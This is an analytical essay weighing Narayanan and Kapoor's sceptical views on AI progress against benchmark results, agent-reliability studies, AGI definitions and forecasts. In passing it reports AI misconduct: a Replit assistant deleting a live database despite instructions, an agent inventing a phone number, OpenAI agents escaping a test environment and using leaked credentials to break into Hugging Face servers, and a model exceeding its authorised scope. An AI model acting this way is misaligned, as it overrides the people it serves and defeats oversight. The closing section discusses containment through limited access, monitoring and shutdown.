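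The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that failed all of them could score at most 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of them. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete repair passes. But broken tasks can account for at most 30 points of the 57-point rise, so at least 27 points must come from tasks in which the engineers and agents found no serious fault. OpenAI also found much less contamination in SWE-bench Pro than in the older benchmark. The models had probably become much better at repairing code, but the overall pass rate does not show how much better.

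### Right on average

Accurate scores can also hide how an agent fails. Suppose one airline's booking agent always handles the same 60% of requests correctly, while another's has a 60% chance of handling any request correctly on each attempt. Both are 60% accurate, but only the first airline can learn which requests its agent will fail on and send those to its staff.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by running each task several times. They define an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeds. This equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With enough runs, the first booking agent would score 1 and the second about 0.04.

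They use twelve such measures. Some concern robustness, such as whether an agent that understands "cancel my subscription" also understands "end my plan". Others concern predictability, including how well the agent's confidence matches its accuracy. The rest concern safety, meaning how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated airline-service tasks from τ-bench. (The airline set had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24.) They ran every task five times, rephrased the instructions, and deliberately made some of the agents' tools fail.

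Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. The newest models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but they still often failed at tasks they had completed on another attempt. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The overall score makes progress look somewhat worse than a customer would find it. A third of the consistency component depends on whether the agent takes similar steps each time, and another third on whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. A passenger who gets her refund won't care what order the agent looked things up in, although an auditor might. Rabanser and colleagues also leave safety out of the overall score because an average could conceal rare disasters, but the score therefore omits one of the clearest improvements. Consistency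 of outcomes was low even when they measured it alone, so their conclusion doesn't depend entirely on these choices. However, it rests on only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and it predates GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026.

Unreliability matters less when someone checks the work. A programmer can benefit from an assistant that is right 90% of the time if she reads its code before running it. Working unsupervised, the same assistant would complete five tasks in a row only 59% of the time, assuming its errors were independent, and some errors do serious damage. For example, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

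### Longer and messier tasks

Kapoor and colleagues have also started a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), in which they give agents long, real tasks and read their logs. In the first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which meant writing a privacy policy, filling in forms and passing Apple's review.

The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, needed because it forgot where it had stored some login details. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on developing the app. The other 97.5% went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which a pass-or-fail score would not have shown. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before they published, because agents may soon be able to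 flood the store with spam. One success can't establish how often an agent would manage this, but it gives companies like Apple time to prepare. A group determined to belittle AI would be unlikely to look for such a result.

Research is a harder test, and it matters more because forecasts of explosive progress often assume *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which speeds it up again. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed. The agent, which ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to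 spend on the language model and further credit for computing. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

The human graders gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired their own computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Their judgement was much worse. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small tests, and left more than half of their language-model budget unspent. When AI reviewers told them that the research was unsound, they added caveats instead of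 starting again. One of the human graders, Viet Nguyen, called the reasoning in the second paper a "'proof by example' fallacy".

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. They may have been harsh, but a separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished drafts, accepted none of them in fifteen rounds. Both papers also broke the conference's page limit. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

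A comparison with people working under the same conditions would have been useful. The original authors had months, and a good doctoral student with six days might also write a paper that deserved rejection, though she would probably not stop early with money left over. Two papers are also a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge a deeper uncertainty about how much of AI development is open-ended research. If most progress comes from improving measurable things, such as the speed of training, then agents that are good engineers could accelerate it considerably without writing a publishable paper.

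### The critics' own forecasts

In late 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor called for a systematic study of predictions by prominent people in the AI industry. Their own predictions deserve the same scrutiny, and most of the relevant ones are in two essays.

The first, "AI scaling myths", appeared in June 2024 in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor saw "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power. They pointed out that the "laws" of scaling describe only how well a model predicts the next word, and that no law governs which new abilities will emerge. They thought companies were running short of good text and that text written by other models would not replace it. In their view, scaling might continue for "a couple of orders of magnitude", or it might already be over.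 They also leaned towards the view that language models can't do much beyond the tasks in their training data.

The second essay, "Is AI progress slowing down?", came out that December, after news reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were having trouble with their next models. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor called it premature to declare scaling dead. They expected rapid short-term gains from *inference scaling*, which means letting a model do more computation before it answers. They thought the gains would be uneven, and greatest in fields such as mathematics and programming, where answers are easier to check. They were less confident about the long run, and doubted that generating millions of tokens would help with any real problems. They also made a separate claim, which needs different evidence, that greater capability has only a weak connection with social and economic effects.

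The programmer Simon Willison warmly praised the essay on 19 December (Willison, 2024). The next day OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model with surprisingly large gains on very difficult tests. Several major news outlets ran headlines suggesting a slowdown the day after the announcement, according to Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, and people who read those headlines were less prepared than the essay's readers.

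FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems compiled by the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 contains the hardest. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro set a record in early 2026 by solving 15 of 48 Tier 4 problems, or 31%. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's own announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives that model 98%. On 12 September, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Astra had solved the last remaining problem. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best models.

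Epoch also corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems in June 2026, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, and the later scores come from the corrected set. The rise from 31% to 88% therefore reflects both better models and corrected questions. However, the improvement from GPT-5.5's score of about 75% to 98% was measured on the same corrected problems.

Results on unsolved problems are harder to explain away. In August OpenAI published results on ten open problems in mathematics, including a disproof of a longstanding conjecture by Alain Connes. Its announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, put the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. At $50 per million tokens, that would be an average of four million tokens per problem. Generating millions of tokens evidently does help with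 some real problems.

No developer could have trained a model on these answers, because nobody had them. That weakens the suspicion that language models can't go far beyond their training data, though a sceptic could reply that proving theorems is a familiar task even when the theorem is new. An OpenAI researcher also said that the company had tried other major problems without success, so the ten problems are a selection. The model wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People still have to read the formal statements, because Lean can't check whether they mean what mathematicians intended.

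Epoch has since adopted a similar approach. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Burnham describes a benchmark of 68 significant problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean within a fixed budget. The benchmark measures only mathematics, but it avoids much of what went wrong with SWE-bench, because training data can't contain answers that don't exist yet and a correct proof doesn't fail for using an unexpected name.

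The prediction of uneven progress has held up, at least loosely. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores a record 170 on Epoch's index of mathematical ability but 164 on its software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Because programs are also relatively easy to check, this comparison doesn't test the more interesting prediction, that writing and translation would gain little.

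Narayanan and colleagues forecast the progress of agents well. In 2024 they noticed that reasoning models performed badly as agents, blamed this on two fixable shortcomings, and suggested that fixing them might let a model produce a complex working app from a prompt. About sixteen months later, their own agent put a simple app in the App Store. They were too cautious about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. They compared the excitement over it to an earlier wave that had produced systems that were excellent at video games and little else, but OpenAI now lists it among the main investments behind Astra.

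The prediction that scaling alone won't lead to AGI is nearly impossible to score. No company now relies on scaling alone, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves complained that nobody had clearly defined AGI. Their phrase "virtually no chance" is also an informal probability for something that has never happened. They published it a month before their essay arguing that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy.

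### Is doom a sales pitch?

Some critics think warnings of catastrophe are themselves hype. Bender and Hanna argue that predictions of doom work as advertising. Their argument has a predecessor in *criti-hype*, a word the historian Lee Vinsel introduced in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and merely turns them into worries. For example, someone who fears that social media firms can control our minds has believed what those firms tell their advertisers.

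Critics also complain that the warnings distract people from harm that AI is already doing. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In a statement written with Bender and two others, Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, said the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. Sinha (2026) repeated the charge in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complaining that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the public conversation in September 2026.

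In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of AI catastrophe makes people less worried about immediate harms. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more.

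This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that each person can only worry a fixed amount. It is less relevant to Sinha's version, because a legislative committee that spends its hearings on extinction has less time for hiring software, and a newspaper has limited space on its front page. Hoes and Gilardi measured what people thought after reading a few headlines, not what editors printed or how governments divided their time and money.

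The claim about advertising is partly about motive, and the companies do have one. Narayanan and colleagues make a similar point about optimism. They note that Ilya Sutskever promoted scaling while OpenAI needed money for it, then announced that the age of scaling was over once he ran a start-up with much less money. But some of the loudest warnings come from people with no AI to sell, such as those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and a warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it.

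Vinsel himself doesn't think hype has much lasting power over users. In How to Think About Technology, he argued in November 2026 that hype encourages people to experiment, but they keep only what they find useful. (He considers AI tools plainly useful for historical research.) If he is right, frightening talk may win a company some curious customers but won't keep them. It could still persuade investors, who have to put in money before anyone knows how useful the technology will be.

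The events of 2026 provide a better test, because a company wouldn't normally withhold a product to advertise it. In July OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and used leaked credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI paused training again in September, according to the Associated Press. It also abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

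These decisions delayed OpenAI and probably reduced its revenue while its competitors went on releasing models, which is hard to reconcile with the view that its talk of safety is only marketing. They are much weaker evidence that anyone there expects extinction. A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's servers has reason to fear lawsuits and new laws. Reuters also reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. That would be a serious defect in any product, and a company could delay a release because of it without expecting extinction.

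## Whether AGI can be defined and recognised

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether the model met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* noted that OpenAI made no formal claim in its launch materials. By contrast, the physicists who watched the first atomic bomb explode in July 1945 could see for themselves that it had worked.

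Narayanan and Kapoor use this contrast in their second argument. "AGI is not a milestone", published in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, gives two reasons why the bomb was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project. Everyone could see when it worked, and its use soon changed the war and then world politics. They expect AGI to have neither property. How quickly AGI would change the world depends on economics and safety, but recognising its arrival would first require a definition of the term.

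The meaning of AGI has shifted over time. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics". According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the term AGI became popular around the turn of the century among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and wanted to return to machines with broad, humanlike abilities. But robots kept struggling with physical tasks, so researchers came to define AGI by mental tasks alone, and later by what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Language models have come much closer to AGI since then, partly because they improved and partly because the definition no longer includes physical tasks.

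### Effects, inner workings and test scores

Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three types, based on a system's effects on the world, its inner workings or its behaviour in tests, and they find a serious flaw in each type.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by its effects, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such a system would be important, but they say the definition describes the state of the world, not a property of the system. For example, an AI can't do a medical researcher's whole job unless society lets it run large experiments on people, which they think society shouldn't do. The system could then fail to meet the definition because of a rule about experiments, however capable it was. They call it "a category error" to test for this kind of AGI in a laboratory, and add that nobody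 will know whether AI can do most jobs until companies have tried it in most jobs.

"Category error" seems too strong, because people often judge what someone could do if given the chance. Examiners can test a medical student's competence before she has a licence to practise. An employer could give an AI system a bookkeeper's permissions for six months and compare its accounts with a person's. But that would test only one job at one firm, and a convincing answer about "most economically valuable work" would need thousands of these trials. The work would also change in the meantime, since tasks that machines do cheaply lose value and people move to others. Farm machinery, for example, already outperforms humans at most of the work that people did in 1800.

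Other researchers define AGI by a system's inner workings, such as whether it understands cause and effect, plans, or learns new skills as people do. Nobody can observe these qualities directly, so researchers use behaviour as a proxy. The best-known example is the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor object that engineers always find a way to build a system that passes such a test but lacks the quality it was meant to reveal. They also expect AI to transform society long before it resembles a human mind in every respect, so they set these definitions aside.

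They dismiss this family a little too quickly, because some inner differences are obvious in use. They themselves note that a model like OpenAI's o3 doesn't learn from experience. If one user teaches it to work with a new software library, the next user has to start again. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, raised a more basic objection when she told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", because different abilities can conflict. Young children, for instance, learn flexibly but plan badly. If she is right, even complete knowledge of a system's inner workings wouldn't settle whether it had general intelligence.

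Most definitions rely on test scores. These are much easier to check, but they raise the problem of construct validity again, since a system can pass a test without being useful.

### Two claims that AGI had arrived

Some people think they will know AGI when they see it. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen said that by this standard he had seen it. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, called o3 a "jagged" AGI, one that is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. Other people thought it was only marginally better than earlier models.

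Narayanan and Kapoor thought calling o3 AGI wasn't crazy, and imagined a better version that could find any web page and run any program. If asked to play chess, it would download a chess engine and beat everyone. This version might satisfy some definitions of AGI and still fail badly at many real jobs. They guessed that people disagreed about o3 because they had different work in mind. The model was fairly good at comparing products, where a mistake does little harm, but nobody had yet released a useful agent for booking travel, which most people find easy.

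Astra revived the disagreement, this time with a result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. Players have to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, first gave it to about 500 members of the public and recorded how many moves they needed. An AI's score depends on whether it finishes and how few moves it takes.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. A *harness* is the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, so Astra keeps its hidden reasoning from one request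 to the next and condenses long histories. The choice of harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the adapter, 34 points more than its best score on the Standard harness.

OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder explained that OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% because the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move. The complaint has some merit, because the people who set the human baseline could remember what they had just been thinking. In that respect, the adapter makes the comparison with a person fairer.

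The Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the rise is still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%. TNW also reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. A definition of AGI therefore has to specify whether the candidate is the model alone or the model with its supporting software, which OpenAI's charter doesn't do.

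ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It declined to call Astra AGI even after it scored 99.9% on the group's test, because the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it didn't change its standard after seeing the result. It also admitted that it had wrongly expected AI to keep needing more moves than people. Astra used fewer than the median player on 96% of levels. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher quoted by Information Age, thinks the "general" in AGI "probably means there will never be a single test".

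Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia made the chips that trained Astra, was less cautious. He announced on 6 September that AGI had arrived without defining it, as Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) observed. Gary Marcus replied that Astra fell short of the conventional definitions. He estimated that it might meet one or two of ten criteria he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

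*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the research firm Forrester, criticizes both men. It objects that Marcus had helped write a different definition of AGI, and that several of his ten criteria look more like superintelligence. The criteria come from a bet he made with Brundage in 2024, so he didn't invent them to exclude Astra. But he could choose between those criteria and the other definition, whereas Huang had no standard for AGI.

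### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI had much more reason than most to agree on a definition. For years, their partnership included a clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause from 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. A court would have found the definition in OpenAI's charter hard to apply. According to documents reported by The Information in 2024, the companies had agreed on a financial test instead. AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This test is more precise than the charter's definition, but profits also depend on competition, so it could misjudge both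 dull products and brilliant ones.

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI (2025) then announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first.

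OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement on 27 February 2026 that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later they amended the agreement. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. OpenAI's announcement of these terms does not mention AGI (OpenAI, 2026), so the removal of the clause is an inference, though one that Willison and The Verge both made. Microsoft (2026) said the new agreement offered greater predictability.

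This history partly contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses. When they wrote, a declaration could have ended Microsoft's rights to technology in which it had invested more than $13 billion. But it would have had that effect only because the two companies had written it into a contract, and they apparently came to prefer terms that didn't depend on the word "AGI". When Brockman said in September that OpenAI had reached AGI, the payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether he was right.

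### Why forecasts of AGI differ by decades

Forecasters need a definition of AGI so that someone can score their answers. Anthony (2016) asked Metaculus users about a contest between a machine and three graduate students in physics, mathematics and computer science, in *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* According to the wording copied in Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, expert interviewers set them all the same exam questions for two hours. By November 2025 the Metaculus forecast had reached 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this question as a definition that a system could meet without being useful.

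Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver award in the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot competition;
- score at least 90% on questions that take common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to;
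- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, in under 100 hours of play.

The system must also be able to explain its answers, so that a developer can't just combine four specialised programs. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four tests because it is the only one in which someone actively tries to make the machine fail.

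A more demanding question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send images and audio. In the wording Matuschak quotes, the system must also assemble a physical model and be able to report its progress.

In October 2026, Metaculus showed a median date of 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. About 1,800 people had answered one question and 1,900 the other, presumably with a large overlap, so most of the three-year gap probably comes from how the questions are worded.

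In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported much later dates from a panel it had asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. This standard is very demanding because a single exception would delay AGI by this definition, for instance if the best psychotherapists stayed ahead. A system could satisfy either Metaculus question without being able to hold down any job. Another could outperform all those professionals but be unable to assemble a model car, so the definitions can't be ranked from easy to hard.

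Wording probably explains much of the gap between 2027 and 2050, but nobody can say exactly how much. The panel and the Metaculus users are different people, and the panel answered in April and May, before Astra appeared. In June, the Metaculus forecast for general AI was still November 2032, according to a list beside Metaculus' *When will an AI program be better than humans*, so about two years of the gap opened after the panel had answered. The panel's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median panellist gave an 80% chance. The panel's overall chance of AGI by 2050 was half of that, or only about 40%, so the difference in outlook is larger than the two dates suggest.

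The range that Metaculus displayed for weakly general AI began on 23 September 2026, which had already passed. That may be correct, because the early rules count the date when somebody first publicly describes a system later judged to qualify, and the forecasters were allowing for the possibility that this had already happened. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has likewise suggested that AGI may already have "whooshed by", as Windows Central put it, whereas there was no such doubt about whether the atomic bomb had arrived.

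### Replacing the threshold

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed replacing the single threshold for AGI with levels. Above "No AI", the levels are emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. A competent system is at least as good as the median skilled adult at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an expert one reaches the 90th percentile. They rated ChatGPT as emerging AGI, roughly equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. But as Scientific American points out, they didn't specify which tasks to use, how many a general system must master, or how to measure human skill. The scheme replaces one disputed boundary with several, though a mistake about any of them matters less because a system rated one level too low is still roughly in the right place.

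"A Definition of AGI" (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and a large group of colleagues including Marcus, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It draws on a theory behind many human intelligence tests to divide cognition into ten abilities, such as mathematics, vision and the storage of long-term memories, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, but both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

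The separate scores are more informative than the total. A system with full marks for nine of the ten abilities and none for storing memories would score 90%, even though it would retain nothing from one day's work to the next. Equal weights are also hard to justify, since lacking one ability can make several others much less useful.

Some forecasters now prefer to predict events narrower than AGI. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, forecasts the arrival of an *automated coder*, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. Such a company could check whether it had one by seeing if it still needed people to write code, though outsiders might have to rely on the company's own account. Narayanan and Kapoor have reason to welcome this change, because they want early warning of recursive self-improvement. They argue that definitions of AGI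 don't capture it, since AGI and recursive self-improvement could each arrive without the other.

Even a target narrower than AGI needs a definition. OpenAI wants to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, but Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they would "define what that means" at that point, according to The Decoder. Waiting until then to define the goal makes it almost impossible for OpenAI to fall short of it.

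Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues go further in a 2025 paper, arguing that researchers should stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal. They think the term makes people seem to agree when they want different things, and lets developers put off deciding what a system is for and whom it should serve, because a general system will supposedly do everything. They want researchers to state specific goals, pursue a wider variety of them and give more people a say in choosing them. A team trying to detect a particular cancer earlier can tell whether it has succeeded. But generality has also been a productive aim, since the same language models now prove theorems and fill in spreadsheets. Even if every university dropped AGI as a goal, governments would still need to anticipate what companies pursuing it might build.

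### Vague words that still work

Narayanan and Kapoor's point that AGI can be identified only in retrospect doesn't show that the concept is useless. Many useful words have vague boundaries. People mature gradually, for example, but the law sets a specific age for adulthood. Economists also argue about what counts as a recession. In the United States, a committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research decides, and it announced only in December 2008 that a recession had begun a year earlier. The concept was still meaningful, since the recession was affecting people's lives, including through job losses, before the committee identified it.

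Most reasonable definitions of a recession give similar dates because output, employment and income usually fall at around the same time. The abilities of AI systems improve much less evenly, so different definitions of AGI could be met at different times. At launch, Astra had a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 but scored no higher than its predecessor on a broad index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to TNW. People use "AGI" for several different things, which is a bigger problem than the term's vague boundary. Choosing a precise cut-off for one meaning won't settle arguments about the others.

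Lawmakers deal with a similar problem in defining "adult" by setting different ages for different purposes. Americans can vote at 18 but can't buy alcohol until 21. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that no regulation could fit every definition of AGI, but a regulation only needs to name the ability it covers. OpenAI did something like this with its model Astra, without having to decide whether Astra was AGI. Axios reported that the company limited access to the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities because they had crossed a threshold in its own safety rules for finding and exploiting unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems.

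The vagueness of the term "AGI" would matter least if AI improved so quickly that a system met all the main definitions within a few months. People could then disagree about exactly when AGI arrived and still agree that it had.

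## Whether AGI would bring sudden change or danger

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AGI would transform the world within a few months, even if everyone agreed it had arrived. In "AI as Normal Technology", their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI's major economic and social effects will take decades to appear. They also think people can keep control of very capable systems. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expected in 2025 that AI would start to improve itself within two to ten years and then become capable enough to overcome most obstacles. Governments will have time to learn from accidents if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but may get only one chance if the AI Futures Project is right.

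### From a new method to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor think even a sudden advance in a laboratory will reach the rest of the economy gradually, because something slows each step by which a new technology affects society. First, researchers invent a method, such as the language model, that gives computers new abilities. Companies then turn those abilities into products, people start to use the products, and organisations eventually rearrange their work around them. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology into products, organisations and habits after its invention.

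Progress in research may be limited by a shortage of new ideas. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but researchers tend to crowd around popular approaches, and for decades most of them neglected the neural networks that today's AI depends on. Narayanan and Kapoor give this limit little weight because their argument rests on the steps after research.

Turning an ability into a product takes longer when mistakes are expensive. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars also improve through practice, but developers can't let them crash millions of times to learn, and developing them has taken more than two decades. An agent learning to book travel would face a milder version of the problem, since somebody would have to pay for the wrong tickets. In addition, much of what a company's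 staff know isn't written down, so an AI system may have to learn it separately at each company.

People may hardly use a product even after it goes on sale. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day.

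Reorganising work is often the slowest step. The Knight essay relies on Paul David's analysis of electrification for this point. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Factory owners gained little from electricity until they laid out whole factories around production lines. They also had to give workers more autonomy and change how they hired and trained people, and they could learn what worked only by trying it.

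The comparison with computing is less clear. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers had reached 20% after three. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and that the figures don't measure how many hours people spent using each. Both objections are fair, but they only make the comparison inconclusive.

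Part of the delay in electrification also has no equivalent in AI. A manufacturer had to buy motors and perhaps put up a new building, while an accountant can start using a new language model in an afternoon. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they expect retraining, reorganisation and legal reform to take as long as ever, and point out that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology. That is plausible, but few technologies have been as general as electricity, and none of them could advise on how to reorganise a factory. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) makes a related objection, that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet.

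### Why capability might not become power

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety is largely separate from their argument about the economy. It depends on a distinction between *capability*, which is what a system can do when asked, and *power*, which is what its surroundings let it change. For example, a highly capable language model can't move any money without access to a bank's payment system, which even a very simple program could use to move millions.

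Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a catastrophe requires a capable system to gain a lot of power and then use it against people's interests. Those who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can stop a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on *alignment*, which means making the system's aims match those of the people it is supposed to serve. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining that much power. A company can give an agent access only to the files it needs, make its actions reversible, monitor it, and shut it off automatically when it exceeds a limit. They expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing part of human work, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to monitoring machines.

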